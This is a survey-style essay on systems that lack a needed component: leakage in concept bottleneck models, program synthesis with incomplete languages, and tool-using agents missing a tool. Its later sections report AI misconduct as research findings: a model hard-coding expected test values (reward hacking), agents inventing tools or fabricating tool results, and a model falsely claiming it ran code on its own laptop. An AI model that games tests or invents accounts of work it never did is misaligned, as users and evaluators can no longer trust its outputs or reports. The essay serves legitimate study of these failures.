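The scores reveal differences that accuracy misses. On one set of computer-generated shapes, two models had 100% accuracy on both the concepts and the answers. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones, which matched the predictions when rounded to the nearest whole number, one model kept its accuracy and the other lost 67 percentage points. Both scores were higher for the model that lost accuracy. Across eight datasets, the correlation with accuracy lost after this replacement ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL, from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL, and from −0.06 to 0.82 for an older score.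 The correlation for CTL was 0.72 on the birds and 0.49 on pictures of skin lesions, so CTL is a useful warning sign but not a substitute for trying the intervention.

Leakage scores can also be low because a model doesn't use its concepts to predict the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both scores for four designs. One scored almost zero on both (0.0017 and 0.0000, against 0.0523 and 0.0124 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model) because it predicts the answer from the image instead.

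CTL scores each concept separately, so it can also miss information that emerges only when several predictions are combined. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) propose a joint measure, I(y; ĉ | c), which is the information the predicted concepts add about the answer once the true concepts are known. They estimate it by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on both the true and predicted concepts, then comparing their errors. In synthetic data, the estimate mostly rose and fell with the leakage they had built in, but it also depended on the type of classifier and was sometimes negative, which is impossible for the real quantity.

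*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a different test, retraining a model after shuffling the concept labels among the pictures. The shuffled labels contain no information about any picture, so a model that still answers well must get its information some other way. The paper also replaces the predicted concepts with true ones and checks whether accuracy drops. It finds strong leakage in a "label-free" model, which uses no human concept labels.

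### Taking concepts off the list

Mahinpei and colleagues removed the third fact from their artificial task and trained the two stages jointly. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network given the true values of the two remaining facts scored 0.875, the highest score possible from those two facts alone. The concept model scored 0.999. Each of its two numbers also predicted the missing fact, with an AUC of about 0.75, although the task was built so that the three facts were unrelated. This is much cleaner evidence than the sorting experiment on football questions, because it shows both that the remaining components strayed from their assigned roles and where the missing work went.

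They then gave the model a spare number with no assigned meaning, hoping it would encode the missing fact, but it did not do so reliably. Over repeated runs, the spare number predicted the missing fact with an average AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4, and sometimes it held information about the other two facts instead.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) went further with the knee x-rays by leaving only one of the ten concepts in each model. The table gives the typical error in the predicted grade, which is on a four-level scale.

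| How the second stage gets its concepts | Error with one concept (range over the ten) | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted, joint training | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Predicted, sequential training | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Predicted, independent training | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, the model could lose nine of its ten concepts and hardly get worse. One single-concept model had an error of 0.44, while using the true value of the same concept gave an error of 0.80. The model's concept output is labelled as a clinical sign, but it is actually an estimate of the arthritis grade.

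Parisini and colleagues repeated the removal on five datasets, with three strengths of concept supervision on each, and found more leakage in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Accuracy stayed about as high as with the full list when supervision was weak but fell when it was strong, which made the gap in the list visible.

Interventions can then make predictions worse. On a skin image dataset with few concepts, *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) found that correcting the concepts raised the average error under both sequential and joint training. The paper suggests leakage as a possible cause.

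### Is some leakage necessary?

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that most researchers in the field are wrong to treat leakage as a defect to remove in most real tasks, because real concept lists are almost never complete. Labelling concepts is expensive, and nobody knows in advance which ones a future task will need. Language models can suggest concepts automatically, but models built on those lists still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. If the list lacks something the answer depends on, no amount of training can make a model accurate unless information beyond the listed concepts also gets through.

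The main experiment kept 22 of the 112 bird concepts. An independently trained model, which has little leakage, identified 47.61% of the birds. A second model had the same 22 concepts plus a side channel of 500 numbers with no assigned meaning, and identified 73.31%. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally well, with average AUCs of 93.90% and 93.65%.

Not all of that gain comes from filling gaps in the list. When Parisini and colleagues trained a second stage on the true values of 22 bird concepts, it reached 83.6%. Their second stage was more flexible than Espinosa Zarlenga's, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the model without leakage fails largely because it mispredicts the concepts it has. Part of the reason may be that Koh and colleagues, who prepared the data, gave every bird of a species the same attributes, whether or not the photo shows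 them. So the side channel is probably correcting errors, as the small counting module did when it discounted overlapping boxes, as well as supplying missing concepts. The practical argument still holds, since a user wants the right species either way.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. They treat each concept's representation as two parts, one that an intervention overwrites and a residual that it leaves unchanged.

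- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), where R is all the residual parts together. The residual has to contain everything about the answer that is in the picture but not in the concepts.
- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where C̄ᵢ is the part of concept i that an intervention overwrites, and the subscript −i means all the other concepts. That part has to contribute as much about the answer as the true concept would. Otherwise a correction would erase something else, or leave a second copy of the concept untouched.

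Information leaked through the decimals of 0.83 fails the test, because a user who overwrites the number with 1 erases it. Information in a separate channel would at least survive that correction.

But separating the two is not enough. After ordinary joint training, the model with 500 spare numbers got no better when someone corrected its concepts, because it had learned to rely on the side channel. The paper's proposed remedy is to have the model also answer each training example with all its concepts set to their true values, and to penalise any error in that answer. This pushes the second stage to use the concepts and the side channel to carry what they lack. The paper proves that minimising the penalty achieves sufficiency, but the proof assumes that interventions are already localised. For localisation, the paper relies on the hypothesis that training favours simple solutions and that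 reading a concept where the intervention puts it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

The experiments support this fairly well. With the penalty, the same model became more accurate as its concepts were corrected. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the model without leakage was with all 22 concepts correct. Espinosa Zarlenga also applied the penalty to an ordinary network that had no other concept training, choosing 22 of its neurons to overwrite. Those neurons came to predict their concepts with an average AUC of about 81%. Four more tasks gave similar results for models whose extra information survives an intervention. On a set of animal pictures with only 9 of 85 concepts, models that stored the extra information in the concept numbers themselves still lost accuracy when someone corrected those numbers.

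The other evidence comes from the weights in the second stage. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights. The penalised model and the model without leakage shared 4.31 of the five on average, compared with 2.01 without the penalty. Two models without leakage, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.45. The penalised model's top five could have been any of 522 inputs, so the high overlap indicates that it uses the named concepts in much the same way as the model without leakage.

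### What can a user still infer?

These results disprove the claim that leakage always makes interventions useless, but they don't show that a user can tell why the model gave its answer. The five largest weights may all belong to named concepts while 500 smaller ones determine the answer in close cases. Some of the decisions must also come from the side channel, because two models with accuracies of 73.31% and 47.61% have to give different answers on at least a quarter of the pictures, although their concept predictions are about equally good.

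Debot and Marra measure this reliance by replacing the side channel's output with a value that does not depend on the picture. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of answers that stay the same. With 1,000 test pictures, the estimate is accurate to within about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence (the paper's worked example gives 2, but its formula gives 4). Models trained only for accuracy scored low, in some cases even when the concepts alone were sufficient. Good results from interventions don't rule out this reliance, because a model can respond to corrected concepts and still take much of its answer from the side channel.

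They also examined the weights of a model that predicts from a photo whether a celebrity is young. Several of the largest belonged to unnamed numbers, so a reader would learn only that "z11" mattered. When they penalized reliance on the side channel during training, the large weights belonged to concepts such as grey hair. Accuracy hardly changed, at 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without, so some of the leakage in such models isn't needed. On a task of adding two handwritten digits, where the concepts are sufficient, flexible models could stay accurate without the side channel. Most models with simple, readable second stages could not, because they needed it to do the addition.

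Espinosa Zarlenga replies that if the list is incomplete, no model can fully explain its predictions, leaky or not. This conflates explaining why the bird *is* a crow with explaining why the model *answered* "crow". An incomplete list can't explain the first, but if the model uses only its listed concepts, they fully explain its answer, even when the answer is wrong. A user can recompute the answer from the concepts and find the mistake. With a side channel, a wrong answer may come from a concept or from one of the 500 unnamed numbers, so correcting every concept may not fix it.

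The user also can't reliably answer some "what if" questions. If a radiologist deletes a bone spur and the grade stays the same, the spur may not have mattered, or the side channel may also have registered it. Koh and colleagues had already excluded such designs because nobody can change one concept in isolation if the picture has another route to the answer. The new penalty makes a second copy less useful, but nobody has proved that it removes the copy. A side channel could also pick up an accidental cue, such as a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its x-rays. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate worry but sets them aside as a problem of neural networks in general. The problem is general, but people choose a concept model partly to be able to spot these shortcuts.

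Evidence from interventions is weakest for models that represent each concept by a vector of numbers. These models produce one vector for "present" and one for "absent", and an intervention selects between them. Parisini and colleagues found that, on two of five datasets, the vector for the correct value also contained more information about the answer than the other vector. Correcting a concept then also gives the model some information about the answer. This can't happen in the same way in Espinosa Zarlenga's main example, where an intervention only sets one number to 0 or 1.

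Forbidding leakage lowered accuracy on the birds by 26 percentage points, and it is also hard to enforce. Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 removes the decimals, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can still capture a surprising amount about the input. They also point out that leakage can be useful to a designer. If the answer is easier to predict from the probabilities than from the rounded values, the list may need different or more detailed concepts, which experts can look for.

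Parisini and colleagues advise designers to train a second stage on the true concepts before building anything else. If even a flexible second stage does badly, the list of concepts is incomplete, and if nobody can extend the list, they conclude that the task doesn't suit this kind of model. That seems right for the cancer example, where a clinician must be able to overrule the model for a stated reason. It seems too strict for naming birds, where a wrong name does little harm and a partial explanation is better than none.

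Some users may not have to choose, because a model with a side channel can answer each question twice, once normally and once with the channel switched off. If the answers agree, the named concepts were enough to produce that answer. If they differ, the user knows that information outside the named concepts changed the result, and can decide whether to trust it.

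## What does a program synthesiser do when its language lacks an operation?

A program synthesiser searches for a program that matches a user's examples or specification. It builds each candidate from a fixed list of operations that do exactly what their definitions say. The concept models could leak because their parts were trained, but if a synthesiser's list lacks an operation, none of the others can be trained to replace it.

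A program synthesiser's domain-specific language (DSL) consists of a list of operations and the rules for combining them. Spreadsheet software, for instance, can fill in a column from a few typed examples by searching a small language of text operations. Designers keep these languages small because every extra operation multiplies the number of possible programs. According to *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023), leaving out a key primitive can make a complex task unsolvable, while including unnecessary ones can make the search intractable.

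### The larger of two numbers

Suppose a user wants max(x, y), the larger of two whole numbers, and the language has only x, y, whole-number constants and addition. Every program then amounts to ax + by + c, where a and b count how often x and y appear and c is the total of the constants. The user gives three examples, (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), each with the answer 1. They require

a + c = 1, b + c = 1, a + b + c = 1

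Subtracting the first equation from the third gives b = 0, and subtracting the second from the third gives a = 0, so c = 1. The synthesiser returns the constant 1, which fits every example but is wrong for most other inputs. A better search would not help, because no other function in this language fits the examples.

Now the user adds a fourth example, (0,0) with the answer 0. This makes c zero, so a and b must both be 1, and then (1,1) gives 2. No program in the language fits all four examples, so the problem is unrealisable, and the synthesiser fails visibly instead of returning a wrong answer.

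The designer might respond by adding "if" with tests for equality, but still no way to test which of two numbers is greater. The synthesiser can now fit all four examples, and a checker looks for an input on which its program fails. That input becomes a new example and the synthesiser tries again. This loop, known as counterexample-guided synthesis, might go as follows:

| Latest example | A program that fits all the examples so far | An input it gets wrong |
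|---|---|---|
| (0,0) gives 0 | if x = y then x, else 1 | (2,0) |
| (2,0) gives 2 | if x = 0 then y, else x | (1,2) |
| (1,2) gives 2 | if y = 2 then 2, else (if x = 0 then y, else x) | (3,2) |

The loop never ends, because the synthesiser can always add another case to the program but can never cover them all. A program of this kind contains finitely many equality tests, and each one that can go either way picks out a line or a few lines in the plane of possible inputs. Away from all those lines, each test always gives the same result, so the program computes a single formula ax + by + c there. But max needs x on one side of the diagonal and y on the other, so a single formula is not enough.

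The program uses a list of memorised answers in place of the missing comparison. Its "if" and "=" operations still do only what their definitions say, so the comparing was left to whoever worked out the answers to the examples.

Two other additions would make max expressible. With a "greater than" test, the program is "if x > y then x, else y". With a loop instead, a program could start a counter at 0, add 1 until the counter has equalled both inputs, and return the counter. This is correct for non-negative numbers, but it takes a million steps if the larger input is a million. The program is also longer, so a synthesiser would take longer to find it.

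A missing operation can therefore lead to a wrong program that fits, a proof that no program fits, an endless list of cases or a long workaround.

### Proving that no program exists

A synthesiser that tries programs in order of length will eventually find a solution if one exists. Otherwise it will search forever, unless there is a proof that none of the infinitely many programs works. *Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Hu, Breck and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool that finds such proofs and explains it using the max problem and the same four inputs.

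Their tool turns the language into a program that makes arbitrary choices. At each step this program picks one of the available operations, so a complete run builds one candidate expression, which it evaluates on all four inputs at once. The program then checks that at least one of the four answers is wrong. Ordinary software for analysing programs tries to prove that this check succeeds whatever the choices were. For max, this last step took half a second.

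The tool proved 59 of 132 test problems unrealisable, while existing synthesisers proved none. Hu and colleagues made these problems by restricting the language of solvable ones, for example by allowing one "if" too few. The proofs get much harder as the number of inputs grows. The proof for the maximum of two numbers took four examples and 1.5 seconds in all, and the proof for three took nine examples and 59 seconds. For the maximum of four, the tool ran out of time after collecting 17 examples.

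*Exact and Approximate Methods for Proving Unrealizability of Syntax-Guided Synthesis Problems* (Hu, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2020) presents a later method, which calculates the set of all outputs that a language can produce on the examples. With the inputs in the order (1,0), (0,1), (1,1), (0,0), the program x outputs (1,0,1,0), the program y outputs (0,1,1,0) and the constant 1 outputs (1,1,1,1). Adding programs adds their outputs, so everything the language can produce is a combination of these lists. The target, (1,1,1,0), is not such a combination.

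For whole-number arithmetic with addition, with or without "if" and "less than", this method can always determine whether some program fits a given finite set of examples, though not necessarily quickly. It solved 70 of the 132 problems, including 11 that the earlier tool could not.

Neither tool gives a reason that a person can easily follow. Kim, D'Antoni and Reps (2023), in *Unrealizability Logic*, developed a system for writing the proofs out in checkable steps. In the max problem, the key fact is that every program f built by addition satisfies

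f(1,0) + f(0,1) = f(1,1) + f(0,0)

The equation holds for x, for y and for any constant, and if it holds for two programs, it holds for their sum. So it holds for every program in the language, however long. The examples would satisfy it only if 1 + 1 equalled 1 + 0, so no program in the language can fit them. Since all the available programs satisfy the equation, a designer who wants to make the problem solvable has to add an operation that breaks it.

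Examples alone cannot always prove that a problem is impossible. In the language with equality tests, some program fits any finite set of examples, but no program is correct on every input. Hu and colleagues proved in their 2019 paper that such problems exist, using the even simpler target of returning x in a language that can mention x only inside equality tests. The logic of Kim and colleagues can handle these cases because its proofs can refer to infinitely many inputs at once.

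Nagy, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Unrealizability Logic*, built the first tool that constructs proofs in this logic. One of their examples asks for a program that copies y into x, in a language that can only test y against constants and set x to a constant. Any one program contains finitely many constants, so x has an upper limit while y has none, and no program can work for every y. The tool can sometimes find the key fact (here, that x has a limit), but a person often has to supply it. While building the tool, Nagy and colleagues also found that the 2023 paper had wrongly claimed a form of completeness, roughly that the logic's rules can prove every true statement of the kind they deal with. The claim fails for programs with loops, but proofs made with the rules are still valid.

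No algorithm can correctly decide in every case whether any program meets a given specification, so the general problem is undecidable. Kim (2024), in *Program Synthesis is Σ⁰₃-Complete*, worked out how hard it is for a general-purpose language with loops. Suppose a device could instantly tell whether any given program is correct on all inputs, which no real computer can do. Using it to test every program in turn would find a solution if one existed, but the search would never end if none did. When a finite set of examples replaces the full specification, the problem becomes about as hard as the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a program ever stops.

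### Why a bigger language can do worse

Adding operations to a synthesiser's language can help it solve new problems, but can also make it fail on problems that it solved before. Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) found both effects in *Overfitting in Synthesis*, which tested five leading synthesisers on 180 problems with six languages of increasing size. Each problem asked for an invariant, a condition that stays true every time a program goes round a loop. When the synthesiser CVC4 gained multiplication by a constant, it failed to solve, within the 30-minute limit, 21 problems that it could solve with a smaller language.

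Part of the reason is overfitting, which means choosing a program that fits the examples but is wrong elsewhere. Padhi and colleagues measure the potential for overfitting by counting such programs. With the four examples of max, the language of addition has none, because no program in it fits them. Adding "if" and equality tests creates infinitely many. The bigger language still lacks the comparison that max needs, but this is harder to notice because some programs now fit the examples.

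The slowdowns came mainly from searching through more programs, though, rather than from overfitting. When one synthesiser solved the same problem with a smaller and a larger language, the larger one was slower in 65% of comparisons. In 67% of those slower cases, the number of rounds with the checker stayed the same, so the extra time mostly went on the search itself. In another 27%, the number of rounds rose, which suggests that the synthesiser proposed more programs that fitted the examples but failed the check. On one problem, it needed 19 rounds and a third of a second with a small language, and 88 rounds and 68 seconds with the largest.

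Padhi and colleagues also proved that no search method can avoid the problem entirely. For example, if a language can express every possible function of the 100 pairs of digits from (0,0) to (9,9), then any synthesiser that learns from examples will need all 100 answers, which is a complete table, to identify at least one of those functions.

Their remedy is to search several languages side by side, from the smallest to the largest, and accept the first program that passes the check. A version that does this within a single search solved more problems than the winner of a 2018 competition for such tools, and was five times as fast on average. The synthesiser can still use the extra operations, but doesn't depend on them when a simpler program passes.

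### Finding useful operations in solved programs

Choosing the operations by hand takes expertise, so researchers have tried to automate it. In library learning, a synthesiser looks for fragments that recur in the programs it has already found, names each one, and uses it as a new operation.

Suppose a language has "greater than" but no "max", and the solutions to several tasks contain expressions such as "if x > y then x, else y" and "if x > 5 then x, else 5". The shared pattern is "if α > β then α, else β". Counting "if", ">" and each use of a variable or constant as one symbol, the pattern takes six symbols. As a named operation, max(α, β), it takes three. Each use saves three symbols and the definition adds six, so the new operation makes the code shorter overall from the third use. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2023) describes Stitch, a tool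 that favours patterns in roughly this way, by multiplying a pattern's size by the number of places where it fits.

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) shows how much a synthesiser can shorten its programs by adding operations to its language. The system alternates between solving tasks, extracting repeated fragments as new operations, and training a neural network to predict which operations a new task is likely to need. From 109 tasks on lists of numbers, it built a library of about 20 operations, including one that finds the maximum of a list and another that uses it to find the nth largest number. The system could then sort a list with five function calls, by taking the largest number, the second largest and so on, and it found this program in under ten minutes. The same program needs 32 calls in the starting language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search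 for it would take more than 10⁷² years.

The gap arises because the number of candidates grows exponentially with program length. With ten choices at every step, there are 100,000 sequences of five calls and 10³² sequences of 32. Adding 20 operations to the library raises the number of five-call sequences to about 24 million, a small increase compared with the reduction from shortening the program.

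Library learning can only add operations that the starting language can already express. Each new operation is an abbreviation, so replacing it with its definition gives back a program in the starting language. DreamCoder could learn to find a maximum only because its starting language already had some way to compare numbers. In a language with only addition, practice would never produce max. If equality tests were added, the solved programs would be lists of cases, and the fragments most likely to recur would be pieces of those lists.

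The operations a synthesiser adds also depend on the tasks it has solved. *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (Wong, Ellis and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that has learned to draw a hexagon with sides of length 3. Compression may produce an operation that draws any regular polygon, but only with sides of that length. A programmer would probably make the length adjustable too, but that version compresses less if every solved task used length 3. Wong and colleagues therefore also train the system on written descriptions of the tasks, so that phrases such as "large six gon" hint at which parts should vary.

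LILO, a system by Grand and colleagues, adds a language model that writes candidate programs in the DSL. One of LILO's tasks is to edit words according to their vowels, but the DSL has single letters and "or" and no operation for vowels. Finding "a or e or i or o or u" by trial means searching up to 26⁵ combinations, about 12 million. The language model has already learned which letters are vowels, so it writes the expression directly, and LILO stores it as a named operation.

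Grand and colleagues compared the libraries themselves by running the same timed search with each, without the language model. The table shows the average percentage of test tasks solved.

| Type of task | Starting language | Library from a version of DreamCoder | LILO's library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing text | 22.0 | 41.6 | 64.3 |
| Questions about scenes | 29.1 | 91.6 | 92.6 |
| Drawing | 0.9 | 30.6 | 41.1 |

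The starting language could express every one of these solutions, so the whole difference comes from making them shorter. At least 41% of the drawing tasks failed only because their solutions were too long to find in the time allowed, though a user who saw the score of 0.9% could easily have concluded that the language lacked the necessary operations.

The names of the operations also mattered. Without the timed search, the language model solved 76% of the text tasks using the starting operations. When it also had new operations with names like "fn_42", it solved only 53%. With descriptive names and explanations written by another language model, it solved 63%. McDermott's advice to call a procedure G0034 is useful for testing whether a part deserves its name, but a language model that has to use the part does better with a meaningful name. Some of the names and explanations were wrong, including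 one explanation that described the sides of a figure as doubling in length when they stayed the same.

### Choosing what a language should leave out

Library learning makes a language more convenient without ruling out any programs. In *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning*, Krogmeier and Madhusudan (2025) address the problem of choosing the whole language. Their method starts with a broad base language and a set of sample tasks, each with training and test examples. It looks for a DSL in which the shortest programs that fit a task's training examples also fit its test examples. Programs that fit the training examples but fail the test examples must be either impossible to write in the DSL or longer than a correct program.

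The max example shows why this is useful. Suppose the language has x, y, constants, addition, and "if" with "greater than". It can express max, but a synthesiser that prefers short programs will still return the constant 1 from the original three examples. If the designer removes the constants, nothing built from x, y and addition alone fits those examples. The shortest program that fits is then "if x > y then x, else y" (or the same with x and y swapped), so the same examples now produce max. A language without constants would be a poor choice for a task that needs them, so the method uses a whole set of sample tasks.

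Krogmeier and Madhusudan prove that, for a large class of base languages, an algorithm can find such a DSL or establish that none exists. The result is theoretical, and the algorithms are very complex. The method also has the same limit as library learning, because it defines the new language in terms of the base language. If the base language cannot compare numbers, neither can any DSL built on it, and somebody still has to notice what is missing and supply the operation.

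### Filling the gap with a neural network

The networks in DreamCoder and LILO help find a program, but the finished program contains only operations from the language. A designer can instead put a network inside the program, as one of its operations. In the max problem, the program could be "if g(x, y) then x, else y", where g is a small network that outputs yes or no and learns from the examples.

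The problem from the earlier sections can occur here too. If y were 5 in every training example, g could get them all right by learning "x is greater than 5". The program would then return 6 for the pair (6,9). Its text appears to compare x with y, but the network never learned to do so. Neural module networks are programs in which nearly every operation can have this problem.

How much of the task the network can take over depends on what it is allowed to output. Since g can only choose between x and y, the worst error it can cause is to return the smaller number. If it could output any number, the shortest program would be just g(x, y), and the network would do the entire task, much as "extract-answer" did for the questions about football. A designer who knows which operation is missing can therefore limit the errors by restricting the network to that operation, but without that knowledge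 the designer has little basis for choosing the limits.

### Language models that write programs

LILO had Codex, an early coding model from OpenAI, write in a small DSL. Today's coding models mostly write in general-purpose languages such as Python, which has max built in and can express any computation. This almost eliminates the problem of inexpressible operations. Lists of cases are still a problem, because every general-purpose language has "if" and equality tests, and a program that looks up the expected answers will pass any fixed set of tests.

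A synthesiser that tries the shortest programs first returns a long list of cases only if no shorter program fits, so the list is a sign that the language lacks something. Such a list is harder to interpret when a language model writes it, because the model may not know a general method, in which case the gap is in its abilities, or it may know one and still write the list. All the conditions for absorption are met when the model can see the tests and its training rewards passing them. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes returned the values the tests expected instead of writing a general solution.

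*ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark from the same year, measures this by changing the tests so that they contradict the written description of the task, which makes the task impossible. A program that follows the description must then fail, so every pass is evidence of a shortcut. The right response is to report that no program meets all the requirements, as the tools for unrealisability do.

If a task is possible, hidden tests will usually expose a list of cases, as (0,0) exposed the constant 1. They become less effective if someone sends each failed test back to the model with its correct answer, because the model can add that answer to the list, as the synthesiser did with (2,0) and (1,2). A complete specification is safer. For max, it requires the result to be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them, and no finite list of answers satisfies this for all inputs. Most software has no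 specification that complete, so its developers have to keep some tests hidden and write new ones once the model has seen the answers.

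## What do tool-using agents do when the tool they need is missing?

A coding model whose language lacks a max function can usually write one. Many tools are harder to replace because they supply information from outside the model, such as this morning's price of a flight, or act in the world, such as by sending an email. Without such a tool, the model may have plenty of capacity and be under pressure to answer, but it lacks the information. Unless the agent finds another route, it can only admit the gap or cover it up.

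A tool-using agent is a language model inside a program that runs tools for it. The program gives the model a list of tools, called a registry, with each tool's name, purpose and arguments. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format, such as the name "get_price" followed by a route and a date. The program pauses the model, runs the tool, adds the result to the text and lets the model continue. Because the model only writes text, it can also write a request for a tool that isn't in the registry, or write a result that no tool produced.

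*AgentRobustBench* (2026) cites bug reports from real software in which agents call "ghost tools", tools they don't have, which often come from a related software library. Another report describes a model that ignored the signal to stop and wrote the tool's response itself.

Suppose a user asks for the price of a flight, and the agent's only tool is a calculator. The agent could respond in several ways:

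| Response | Example | What someone could see |
|---|---|---|
| Say so and stop | "I can't look up fares" | The answer states the problem |
| Ask | Ask the user to paste in the fare | The answer states the problem |
| Answer unaided | Give a typical fare from memory | The log contains no call, but the answer may look normal |
| Misuse another tool | Type a remembered fare into the calculator and report the output | The log contains a valid call to a real tool |
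| Invent a tool | Call "get_price" | The log contains a name that isn't in the registry |
| Invent a result | Claim to have checked and found a fare of $212 | The answer mentions a check that the log doesn't contain |
| Work around the obstacle | Find the fare by some other route | The log contains the calls, but not whether the user would have allowed them |

A user who sees only the final answer can reliably notice only the first two. Misuse of a real tool is hard to spot even in the log. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" among the deceptive behaviours the company tracks, and in those cases the model really has the tool it calls. An agent can also mislead by offering to book, send or fetch something when no available tool can do it. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of answers from tool-using models, has a separate label for answers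 that make such offers.

### Training, reasoning and invented tools

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) introduces SimpleToolHalluBench, a test of tool hallucination, which means calling or reporting on a tool that does not exist, or using an irrelevant one as if it fitted. The test uses 296 tools and has two parts. In one, the user names a tool and the model has no tools. In the other, the user describes a need and the model has only one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Reviewers discarded queries that a model could partly answer from general knowledge, so the remaining queries could be answered only with the missing tool.

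When the small model Qwen2.5-7B was asked to use a tool to find a restaurant's address, it responded that it would, then gave a made-up address: 123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA.

Yin and colleagues then trained this model by reinforcement learning on artificial tasks that required several tools. One version had to write out its reasoning before each call, and another made its calls directly. The table shows how often each version hallucinated and its score on the training task.

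| Qwen2.5-7B | No tools (%) | Irrelevant tool (%) | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Trained without written reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Trained with written reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |

Every training task came with the tools needed to solve it, so calling a tool was always a sensible start, and the model never earned a reward for reporting a missing tool. The increase in hallucination is unsurprising, but the gap between the two trained versions is large.

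Yin and colleagues attribute the gap to the reasoning, since everything else about the training was the same. But the version with reasoning also learned much more, gaining 0.23 on the training task compared with 0.06, so some of the extra hallucination may come from a stronger habit of calling tools. Their other experiments suggest this is only part of the explanation, since training on school maths problems, which involve no tools, also raised both hallucination rates. A general decline doesn't explain the result either, because the model's ability to follow instructions fell only slightly after the tool training with reasoning, from 62.4 to 59.8 on one standard test.

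Larger models did much better, although the versions that reason still did worse than the versions that don't:

| Model | No tools (%), without and with reasoning | Irrelevant tool (%), without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1 and 8.8 | 46.6 and 50.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.7 and 6.1 | 23.3 and 30.7 |
| DeepSeek, 671 billion parameters | 10.8 and 17.6 | 33.8 and 42.6 |
| Kimi K2, 1 trillion parameters | 1.0 and 4.4 | 15.5 and 21.3 |

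Rates were higher with reasoning in all 16 of the paper's comparisons across both tests, but some of the increases were tiny. With no tools, Kimi K2's rate rose from 1.0% to 4.4%, or from 3 queries to 13. Rates were far higher with an irrelevant tool than with no tools, perhaps because having a tool available encourages a model to call something. The instructions also differed, since only the second test told the model how to make calls.

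### How newer models do

Tests from 2026 suggest that the best models now usually notice when a tool is missing. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and hold back in the other. In one of its eight categories, the agent lacks a tool the task needs. Counting only the tasks each model completed with the tool, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 held back every time without it. GPT-5.5 held back in 77.8% of cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 57.2% and the older GPT-4o in 47.5%. Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, so a model with a perfect score could still have a true failure rate of around 10%.

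A missing tool was the easiest of the eight problems. On average, the models got both halves of a pair right 67% of the time in this category, compared with 28% when the evidence was contradictory. A model can discover a missing tool by reading the registry before acting. Some models had more trouble when a tool existed but failed during the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of holding back fell from 100% to 60.3%, while GPT-5.5's rose to 92.9%.

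Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, created impossible tasks by removing tools from four existing benchmarks. They had three strong models solve the original tasks, then removed the tools that all three had used. For example, if one model used "search", "price" and "book" and the others used only "price" and "book", they removed "price" and "book". They then told nine models to check whether each task was still feasible and to stop if it wasn't. GPT-5.5 did best, wrongly continuing on 23.5% of the tasks, averaged over the four benchmarks. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, continued on 73.9%. When GPT-5.5 failed to stop, it used about 4.5 times as much text as when it stopped.

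Reasoning often helped in this test. It lowered the rate of wrongly continuing from 75.7% to 61.1% for one mid-sized Qwen3.5 model and from 72.4% to 57.8% for another, though the rate rose from 40.0% to 44.7% for the largest. This seems to contradict Yin and colleagues, but Cheng and colleagues explicitly asked the models to consider feasibility. Reasoning may help a model check feasibility when asked, but otherwise the model may use it to find some way to answer.

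One of the four benchmarks, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, has its own tests for missing functions. Its "irrelevance" questions include only functions that don't fit, and a model passes if it makes no call. Another part withholds a function until later in the conversation, so the model has to wait for it. Scores on such tests depend partly on the program around the model. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran seven benchmarks with one common program, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the irrelevance questions dropped from 93.7% to 77.7%, while a Qwen3 model's score hardly changed (79.9% and 79.8%). A small difference between two models on a leaderboard is therefore weak evidence of which one would report a missing tool in somebody else's software.

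### Claims of work that never happened

A model can avoid calling nonexistent tools and still claim to have used one. In April 2025, the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 repeatedly claimed to have run code, though it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation, it said it had run the code on its own 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT, and copied the numbers into its answer. Transluce suggested that this happens partly because the software discards the model's reasoning after each turn, so when a user asks how the model got an answer, it no longer has access to that reasoning and makes up a plausible explanation.

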